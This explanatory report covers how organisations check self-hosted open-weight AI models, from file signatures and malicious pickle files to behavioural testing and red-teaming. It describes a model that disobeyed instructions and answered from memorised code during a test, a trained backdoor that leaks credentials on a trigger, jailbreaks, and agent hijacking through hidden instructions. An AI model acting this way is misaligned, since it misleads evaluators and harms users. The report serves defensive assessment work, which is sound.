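# The shortage of people who can assess open AI models for safety, compared with the general cybersecurity skills gap

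## What is an open-weight model, and who is responsible for checking it?

A trained AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it, and these are called open-weight models. An organisation that runs a downloaded model has no provider to check or monitor it. Someone else has to do that work, and it is not clear that enough people know how. The problem may be part of the shortage of cybersecurity staff that employers have complained of for years, but that depends on what the work consists of and who ends up having to do it.

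### Open weights and open source

During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs fit the training examples better. The open models now on offer contain from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). A person who opens the file sees only numbers and can't read from them what the model will refuse to do.

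An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer may still keep the training data and code secret, and the licence may restrict commercial use. People often call such models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Besides the weights, the developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it cannot share, but must describe it.

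*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the leading models people call open source do not meet this definition, because their developers withhold the data and the training process. The definition is also disputed. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that it did not win support and that usage has drifted from "open source" to "open weight". Many people now treat openness as a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, places Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 at the level where only the weights are available. It places BLOOM, a model from the BigScience project, one level higher because its data and code are also available, with some restrictions on use.

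How open a model is affects how thoroughly it can be assessed. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that users who lack the data and code may be unable to audit a model fully. The organisation has an interest in saying so, but the point seems right, because a tester with only the weights can run and probe the model but cannot look up what it was trained on.

### Hubs, and copies of copies

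Most people get open models from a model hub, a public site where developers post them. The largest is Hugging Face. Gillin reports that the chip maker Nvidia bought the company in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion and that the site hosts more than 3 million models. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to Hugging Face data cited by the Open Source Initiative.

A great many of the rest are altered versions of something else. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) in full citation, is one study that had to draw the line for its annotators: a model counts as derived if its maker started from another model's weights, and does not count if the maker merely reused the design. There are three common ways to derive one:

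- Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.
- Compression, most often in the form called quantization, stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest case, with models A and B of the same design, each new weight is *t* × (weight in A) + (1 − *t*) × (weight in B), and the person doing it only has to pick *t*.

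That last method takes little skill, and people do it on consumer hardware. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on one Hugging Face leaderboard are merged. A single model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, traces 146 to IBM's Granite 3.1.

Modifying a model can affect its safety because it changes the same weights that the developer adjusted to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken these safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* adds that standard evaluations often miss the damage. According to joint guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, summarised in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), merging or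 compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards, even if it does its job as well as before. So a good test result for the original model is only weak evidence about the copy an organisation downloaded.

### Who does the checking

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts a closed model can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and, as a last resort, discontinue the model. Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer do any of these things for that copy.

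*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. A hub like Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

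The table sets out how the work divides. "Deployer" here means the organisation that puts the model to use in its own IT systems.

| Task | Hosted closed model | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Provider | Original developer, to a standard of its own choosing; nobody in particular for a modified copy |
| Confirm that the file is the developer's original | Provider, on whose servers it stays | Deployer |
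| Filter inputs and outputs | Provider | Deployer, who can also switch the filters off |
| Watch for misuse | Provider | Deployer |
| Fix a flaw | Provider, for all customers at once | Developer may publish a new version; deployer has to install it |
| Withdraw the model | Provider | Deployer, for its own copy only |

The division between the two columns is not quite as clear as it looks. A provider sees little of what its customers build, so even the user of a hosted model has to ask whether it suits the purpose. The original developer of an open model has usually done some testing that the deployer can build on. The amount of testing is uncertain, because the Centre for Future Generations found large differences between companies and no common standard for deciding when a model is fit for open release. Some customers also buy access to an open-weight model hosted by a third company, so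 they have a provider, but not the one that built the model.

The law follows this division only loosely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification is significant. But the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes deployers of modified models liable for defects, so a deployer may be held responsible for a model's failures without having had any legal duty to test it as a provider would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone alters a model for harmful purposes.

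People still disagree about whether open models are more dangerous overall. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that capable open-weight models get harder to control because nobody can revoke or update them. Nvidia replies that misuse is a risk of all powerful AI, not open systems in particular. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports both positions. Nvidia has a point, since people also get round the safeguards of closed models. But the disagreement is mostly about misuse by outsiders. Whichever side is correct, an ordinary company that wants to run an open model responsibly still has to deal with the right-hand column of the table.

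### Why organisations take this on

A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines and never send sensitive records to another company. It can fine-tune the model for a specialised task or a language that large providers neglect, and no supplier can change or retire the version it uses. Open weights also make it easier for competent people to assess a model well. Outside researchers can examine the weights and compare a developer's claims with what the model does. Tse and colleagues note that testers can also attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would have, which makes their exercises more realistic.

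Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found that cost and privacy were developers' top reasons for choosing a model. Buyers overestimate the savings from an open-weight model if they leave out the cost of staff to run and check it, and it is not clear how many buyers include that cost.

### How common open models are

For the most often quoted survey, from 2025, McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation questioned more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. In McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, over half of the respondents reported using open-source technology in each of three areas: data, models and tools. 63% said their organisation used an open model, rising to 72% in the technology industry, and 76% expected their organisation's use of open-source AI to grow. The survey uses "open source" loosely,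 counting Meta's Llama, and does not show who hosted the models.

The nearest equivalent for 2026 is a survey that the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May. It covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, so its results are a poor guide to the average organisation. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Only 51% of the open-model users had one in production (in live service), compared with 63% of the closed-model users. That works out to about 40% of all the developers surveyed running an open model in production and about 45% running a closed one.

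Traffic figures look more dramatic. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests on to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. The firm also warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Requests through a gateway generally go to a company that hosts the model, so they show that customers are choosing open models, not that they are running them on their own computers.

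Reporters who asked large companies directly found lower adoption. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that open-weight models were "far from the norm" in enterprise AI in August 2026, though many firms were experimenting with them and use was higher in highly regulated industries. Together, these findings suggest that most technically active organisations use open models somewhere. The share that host one themselves in live service is smaller, but none of these figures measures it.

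### What kind of shortage?

The SlashData survey found that the share of closed-model users with a model in production rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises. Among open-model users, it rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData reasons that if the obstacle were resources or in-house expertise, large firms would show the same increase for open models, since they can afford both. It blames immature tooling instead.

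This argument is reasonable but not decisive. The line would also be flat if hardly anyone had the expertise, because large firms couldn't buy it either. The survey is also about deploying models, which an organisation can do without assessing them. In a separate survey of chief information officers by the investment firm a16z, more than a third of the companies preferred proprietary models and gave limited in-house AI talent as one of the reasons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

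A "shortage" can mean a workforce gap or a skills gap. A workforce gap is the number of workers employers say they need minus the number available. If a country's employers say they need 100,000 security staff and 80,000 are available, the gap is 20,000. Well-known estimates of the cybersecurity workforce gap, which have run to several million people worldwide, are only as accurate as employers' judgment of what they need. A skills gap is a lack of particular abilities among the staff an organisation has or can hire. A company can fill every security post and still employ nobody who can tell whether a language model is fit for use. Hiring more people with the same skills would shrink the workforce gap but not this skills gap.

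### Security and safety

Which skills are missing depends on what an assessment has to cover, which is both security and safety. Assessors need to check whether the model or its files can harm the system that runs them, since a model file can carry malicious code. They also need to check whether the model's behaviour is acceptable for its intended use, which varies by setting. For example, a model that discusses drug doses freely may be suitable for a hospital pharmacy but not for a school.

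The two questions need separate checks, because an untampered file from a reputable developer may hold a model that gives bad medical advice, and an altered file may hold a model that passes every test. Microsoft and Nvidia tell organisations to establish where a file came from before testing how the model behaves because, in words quoted by Markovic, "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". Ideally, organisations would confirm the origin by checking the file's cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

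Some attacks fall between the two. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to train a backdoor into a small open model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. When the researchers ran the model inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials. The harm was an ordinary security breach, but it came from the model's learned behaviour. A signature proves only that a file is the one its maker signed, so it offers no protection when the maker is the attacker.

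Microsoft and Nvidia sort the risks of open-weight models into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Security departments are familiar with the first two but mostly not with the other three, so a deployer that gives its security staff the whole assessment is asking them to judge risks they weren't trained to assess.

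## How is a downloaded model file checked, and what skills does that take?

Checking the file itself is more familiar work for security staff. The assessor treats the download as unknown software and, without prompting the model, finds out where the file came from, whether anyone has altered it and what it could do to the computer that opens it. Companies have checked ordinary software this way for decades, so their existing staff should be able to do most of this work. The exceptions mostly involve Python, the programming language used to build and run most models.

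### Publisher, base model and licence

The easiest check is to read the model's page on the hub to see who published the model, which base model it derives from and whether the files fit the description. This would have caught a malicious upload that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026). The page advertised a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a connection through which an attacker could control the machine. The model had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners caught it.

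An organisation that runs many models also has to keep track of what it learns about each one. For ordinary software, companies keep a software bill of materials, a structured list of components with their versions and licences. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the companies can look up which of their products contain it. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets, and includes the base model and any documented limitations.

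These lists are easy to produce but often not very informative. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using an open-source tool that collects information from each model's page. Every list had the required fields, which do little more than identify the model. Entries on limitations, safety risks and responsible use were often thin or missing. The tool can't supply information the publisher left out, and it doesn't check the publisher's claims.

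An IT asset manager, or whoever approves third-party software, could do all this. That person would have to learn how fine-tuning, merging and compression produce new models from existing ones, and to treat the "base model" entry as the uploader's unverified claim.

Staff who already review open-source licences can also review the model's licence. Erfan and colleagues note that a model may come with its own licence, restrictions on its training data, terms on responsible use and limits on redistribution. Reviewers used to standard software licences will have to read these terms individually, and for a derived model they should also read the base model's terms.

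### Is it the file the publisher released?

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash, so if the hash of a download matches the one the publisher posted, the copy is exact. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website can probably also replace the hash next to it.

Signatures deal with this by tying the hash to an identity. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a software signing system. The developer logs in through an account with a service such as GitHub or Google, and a certificate authority issues a one-time certificate for that identity. The developer's software then signs the file, and a public log records the event. According to *Sentry* (2025), the software signs only the hash, which is convenient for models of many gigabytes.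 The person who downloads the file checks that the hash matches, that the signature is valid and that the right account signed. A person has to decide at least once which account should have signed, because the software can't determine that.

Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that signatures are worth checking even on files from a large, well-run hub, because the hub's protections no longer apply once a file passes through mirrors, company proxies or transfers to machines with no internet connection. Organisations that host their own models for privacy are likely to use such arrangements.

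Compressed models are harder to check. The developer signs the original weights, but people who run models on their own hardware typically use a compressed copy, usually made by someone else. That person can sign the copy, which shows who made it but not that it is a faithful compression of the original. To check that, someone has to repeat the compression and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and found none that disclosed enough information to do this.

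The zero is a little unfair, since GGUF has no field for some of the required information, such as the compiler settings. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Reproducing a file is therefore possible, but it takes somebody who knows the compression software well. Most organisations would do better to download the signed original and compress it themselves.

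A platform engineer who already verifies software packages can check hashes and signatures with hardly any new training. They mainly need to learn which file the signature covers.

### Why opening a file can run code

To save a model, a program turns it into a sequence of bytes that another program can turn back into a model. Python's built-in method for this is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and when somebody opens the file, Python carries out the instructions one by one.

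*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why loading a pickle file is dangerous. One kind of instruction in the file imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with inputs stored in the file. Legitimate models need these instructions to rebuild their more complicated parts, but the same instructions can call Python functions that run operating-system commands. Such a command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has typed a prompt.

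Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this risk. A safetensors file contains the model's weights but no instructions that Python could run. The model's program code usually comes from a standard library, but some models need custom code from their publisher, which runs on the user's machine when the model loads. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this practice, which users permit through a setting called "trust remote code". A company that requires safetensors but leaves this setting on may still run custom code from a publisher it doesn't know. The format also does not affect what the weights have learned, including any backdoor.

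Pickle use seems to be declining slowly. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the decline, but it does suggest that most publishers of new models have switched to other formats while many older models remain in use.

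Restricted loaders for those older models block any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has used one by default since late 2024, but it can be too strict. In a sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% had a model it would block. One was a language-processing model with over a million downloads, whose own library switches the restricted loader off. The researchers established that the model was harmless by reading its instructions and then the library's source code. They note that this would be a lot of work for every user to repeat for every model.

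Other formats advertised as safe to load also deserve some suspicion. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six new vulnerabilities in two of them, Keras and Skops, each of which let a malicious file run code. The developers have since fixed them. Google's security team told the researchers that a truly safe mode isn't really possible in Python, because "models are code".

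An application security engineer is the natural choice for this check and will know the general problem from web software. The engineer would need to learn a list of file formats, the settings of a few loading functions and the habit of looking for custom code. A rule of "safetensors only, no custom code" makes the check nearly mechanical, so expertise is needed mainly for models that require an exception.

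### What file scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a model file without loading it. They identify the functions the file would call and compare them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. A scanner can miss a malicious file because its list is incomplete or because it can't unpack that type of file. It raises false alarms because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones.

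These scanners often miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. Ali and Case ran four of them on 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, and the scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93%. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and it flagged 177 of about 700 harmless models. They also inspected the 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all were harmless.

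Running several scanners doesn't necessarily work better than running one. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from eBay, tested scanners on a purpose-built set of 70 malicious and 65 harmless files, not counting renamed copies. ModelScan made no mistakes on the files it classified, but it classified only 49.6% of them. ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious files but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding the other scanners' alarms to ModelAudit's changed neither number. The harmless files ModelAudit flagged did contain features that can run code, so a cautious security team might want the warning.

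Newer tools do better, at least in their makers' own tests. Ali and Case load each model in isolation and record its requests to the operating system. On an independent test set, their tool raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones, usually because the planted code did something harmless when it ran, such as printing a message. Qin and colleagues give a language model the relevant instructions from the pickle file and ask whether they look like normal loading. This caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. If these results hold up elsewhere, such tools could remove much of the tedious work of sorting alarms.

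For now, people have to do this work. A security operations analyst, whose job already includes sorting antivirus alerts, can run a scanner and deal with clear results, but has to learn that a clean label may mean only that the scanner couldn't handle the file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious Skops files to Hugging Face, with its permission, and the site labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Deciding whether an alarm is real takes a malware analyst who can read pickle instructions and knows what the model's library normally does, and fewer organisations have one than have a security operations analyst.

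### How many files are malicious?

The published rates differ by a factor of nearly 300, mostly because they count different things.

| Scan | Examined | What counted | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, uploads of March to May 2026 | 105,000 Hugging Face models | Harmful action when run | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | Harmful action when run | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |
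| Earlier academic study, cited by Ali and Case | Over 705,000 Hugging Face models | Malicious code in the file | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| The security company Protect AI, to April 2025, cited by Digregorio and colleagues | 1.41 million repositories | Anything "unsafe or suspicious" | 51,700 models | 1 in 27 |

The last row counts alarms, and the scanner tests above show that an alarm can be weak evidence of malice. The first two rows are better evidence, but they are minimums because they include only what one tool caught. Ali and Case also ran the conventional scanners on a subset of 10,000 models, which raised 565 alarms. Manual inspection confirmed eight malicious models, five of which their own tool had found. That is 1 malicious model in 1,250, and about 70 false alarms for every real one.

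Ali and Case describe only two of the first 41 "malicious" results as real-world malware, so many of the others were probably tests or demonstrations. They also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs, and found nothing malicious. An organisation that downloads well-known models from established publishers probably faces a lower risk than the first two rows suggest. The risk is higher if staff can try any model newly uploaded to the hub.

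### Dependencies and isolation

A model needs other software to run, including a library such as PyTorch, drivers for the graphics processor and a program that serves the model to users. Any of these can have a flaw, and attackers sometimes tamper with them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package. Attackers published versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines, and developers worked out what was happening by sharing their findings in public discussions.

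Updating AI packages is routine work for a vulnerability manager, who keeps an inventory of software and updates whatever has a known flaw. The unfamiliar part is that AI packages often depend on particular versions of one another, so a security update can stop the model from working. The manager needs to test updates with someone who runs the model.

Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. The deployer runs the model in a container or virtual machine, under an account with few privileges, and blocks network connections that the model doesn't need. Both of the malicious models that Ali and Case describe in detail had to connect to an outside server, one to receive commands and the other to send out stolen information. Blocking outgoing connections would have kept both from reaching the attacker, but the code would still have run.

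Incoming connections matter too. Nguyen and colleagues quote a discussion in which a developer warned that users of an image-generation program had unknowingly exposed more than 1,000 copies of it to the public internet with a single startup option. Network and cloud engineers routinely prevent this kind of mistake, but they would have to learn which connections a model server needs and that some of these programs download files automatically.

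### How far security skills carry over

The study by Nguyen and colleagues, first posted in December 2025, gives some idea of what goes wrong in practice. They collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from linked projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and trained a classifier to pick out the ones about security. The classifier found 312,423, and the researchers added 445 that they had confirmed by hand, for a total of 312,868. They then read a sample of 753 and recorded the problems and proposed solutions.

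| Area | Typical problem | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Crashes from incompatible software; files that run code on loading | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | Outdated or malicious packages | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Harmful output; inputs that manipulate the model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Leaks of private data | 77 | 6 |

The first two areas are the ones conventional security staff know, and they account for 84% of the problems and 94% of the solutions. Solutions are much scarcer for problems with the model or its data. The study does not report what share of problems developers solved. A post could mention several problems or solutions, and a proposed solution may not have worked.

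The 84% figure probably overstates how conventional the work is. The researchers counted crashes and incompatible software as security problems, and those were the largest group. Developers are also more likely to report a crash than a subtle fault in a model's behaviour. Fewer than 0.1% of the discussions linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, so a security team that relies on the catalogue alone will miss much of what developers discuss.

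A little evidence suggests that a security background helps. Digregorio and colleagues showed 53 people who load or share models two versions of the same Keras loading code. With "safe mode" off, 44 of them worried that the file might run code, compared with only eight when it was on. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 with safe mode on, although the researchers had found ways around it. The eight who still worried included four of the nine cybersecurity specialists and four of the other 44 people. These numbers are tiny, five of the nine specialists did not raise the concern, and the survey measured wariness rather than the ability to check a file.

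A competent security team should be able to do most of the file checks after some training in formats and tools. It may lack someone who can read a model's custom code or decide whether a scanner's alarm is real. An organisation can often manage without that person by refusing pickle files and custom code, and choosing a different model.

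## How is a model's behaviour tested, and why is that harder?

Testing a model's behaviour means running it, giving it prompts and judging the answers. This is harder than checking a file, because an answer that suits one organisation may be unacceptable at another, and because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose an insurer has downloaded an open model, confirmed that the file is genuine, and wants the model to answer customers' questions on its help desk. The table lists the steps in testing it and the staff who might be able to carry them out.

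| Step | Main skill | Who at an insurer might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Define unacceptable behaviour | Knowledge of the domain | Claims and compliance staff |
| Choose or write tests | Knowledge of the domain; statistics | Claims staff with an actuary |
| Run the tests | Machine learning | Whoever set up the model |
| Grade the answers | Knowledge of the domain; statistics | Claims staff with an actuary |
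| Red-team the model | Adversarial thinking | Security staff, for part of it |
| Test again after any change to the model | All of the above | The same people again |

Security staff appear in only one row before the retesting. An insurer has an advantage over most organisations because it already employs actuaries, who know statistics. A school or small clinic running the same model would have to find that skill elsewhere.

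### Deciding what to test

The claims staff start by writing down what the model must not do, such as telling a customer that a policy covers flood damage when it doesn't, or revealing another customer's details. The definitions need to be precise enough that two people who read the same answer agree on whether it failed. A claims manager can decide whether a wrong answer is still a failure if the model adds that the customer should check the policy, but a security engineer probably can't.

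The cheapest tests are public benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They don't cover the insurer's own policies, and the model's training data may have included the questions, which would raise its score. A benchmark can also measure something narrower than it seems to. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), contains a good example. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models for the US government. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

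CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests about hacking to GLM-5.2. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, an input meant to get round a model's safety training. CAISI then gave it 10 tasks that involved developing a working attack on a piece of software, step by step, over up to 300 turns, and it never refused. A tester who used only the 30 requests would have thought the model's safeguards were much stronger.

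Official guidance exists for this kind of testing. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide for technical staff, including those at deployers. It suggested that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

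Both guides are useful, but they cover the most mechanical part of the job. The Network's guide excludes red-teaming, writing new tests and interpreting results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, which is most of what the insurer wants to know. The Network says these areas matter and may cover them in later guides. For now, the insurer's staff would have to rely on their own judgment or on scattered research papers.

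### Running the tests and grading the answers

Software can send the prompts and save the answers, but running a test still takes someone who knows machine learning, because small differences in set-up change the results. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks fell by 5–10%. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, as a deployer would, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had configured the model correctly.

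The Network warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of testing a degraded copy. The cause may be the compression, a bug in the software that serves the model, or an error in the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The fault can be hard to spot because the model still produces fluent text. If the insurer fixes it between testing and launch, the system it puts into service will differ from the one it tested.

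The same prompt can also produce different answers each time it is sent. Operators can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but the Network notes that some remains even at zero. A tester therefore has to send each prompt several times to check whether a good answer was luck.

A claims handler could probably read 300 answers in a day or two. For thousands, testers usually have a second language model grade the answers against written criteria. The Network advises checking a representative sample of these grades against human judgments. If the tested model rarely fails, the sample may contain no failures, in which case testers can't use it to estimate how many the automated grader misses. One remedy is to add some bad answers that the claims staff have written.

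A test score can mislead even when every answer is graded correctly. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. It sometimes used the memory only to confirm a flaw it had already found, so not all of these successes depended on memory. But a score based on correct answers alone would overstate how well the model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

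Irregular then told GLM-5.3, in separate tests, not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular noticed because it reviewed the transcripts. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a model that gives the right answer about a claim after opening a file without permission. A grader who sees only the answer would pass it.

### What 300 clean answers show

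Suppose the insurer sends the model 300 prompts and every answer passes. Suppose also that the prompts are independent and representative of what customers ask, and that the graders make no mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, each answer has a 1 − *p* chance of passing, and the chance that all 300 pass is (1 − *p*)^300. With a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

If the model failed 1% of the time, it would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time, and less often if its failure rate were higher. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in *n* tests, the bound is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is reasonably large.

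If customers ask 2,000 questions a day, a 1% failure rate means 20 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean answers aren't enough to rule out 20. To rule out more than one failure a day (1 in 2,000), the insurer would need to test about 6,000 prompts without a failure.

The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

| What happened in the test | 95% upper bound | Possible failures a day |
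|---|---|---|
| 300 independent prompts, no failures, perfect grading | 1.0% | 20 |
| The same, but the grader misses one failure in five | 1.2% | 25 |
| The same as the first row, but one answer fails | 1.6% | 31 |
| 30 questions, each phrased ten ways; all ten versions pass or fail together; no failures | 9.5% | 190 |

The last row is an extreme case, but a tempting one, because a language model can turn 30 questions into 300 in seconds. The spreadsheet would still show 300 passes. A security engineer might not think to ask where the prompts came from, as an actuary probably would.

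Testers can also easily spoil a test by using it twice. If the first run produces five failures, the natural response is to adjust the model's instructions and rerun the same 300 prompts until they all pass. The instructions then fit those 300 prompts, so passing them is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the next customer. The Network recommends keeping the final test questions entirely separate from those used for adjustments, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

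The test prompts also have to resemble what customers will ask. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The 3/*n* rule estimates the second from the first only if the test questions are a fair sample of that wider set. Last summer's help-desk queries may be a poor sample of what customers ask in the week after a flood. No formula corrects for that, so somebody who knows the business has to anticipate how the questions will differ.

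### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, the tester deliberately tries to make the model fail. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because an attacker won't choose prompts at random. If one phrasing in a million gets the model to reveal customers' details, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

The best-known official results concern the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

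CAISI also tested for agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by reading and sending email. An attacker hijacks it by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This matters to the insurer if it plans to let the model read documents that customers upload.

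NIST's announcement was openly political and quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look carefully at which models and tests CAISI chose, but presentation can't explain a difference as large as 94% to 8%. The bigger limitation is that the results describe models from 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer ones since.

They are also a poor guide to other Chinese open models. In CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked. Public jailbreaks often made the model's answers to malicious requests less detailed. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new hijacking attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. An organisation that tried only the public attacks would have missed this difference.

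Two months later, a team at Anthropic reported much worse results for the next version, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in the comparison. The two teams also used different tests, and it isn't clear how much of the change comes from the new version and how much from the testers.

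A comparison between open and closed models can also be unfair if only the closed models are tested with filters. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left on the filters that American providers run around their closed models, while GLM-5.2 had only whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the filters, which a deployer can add to an open model, rather than from the models.

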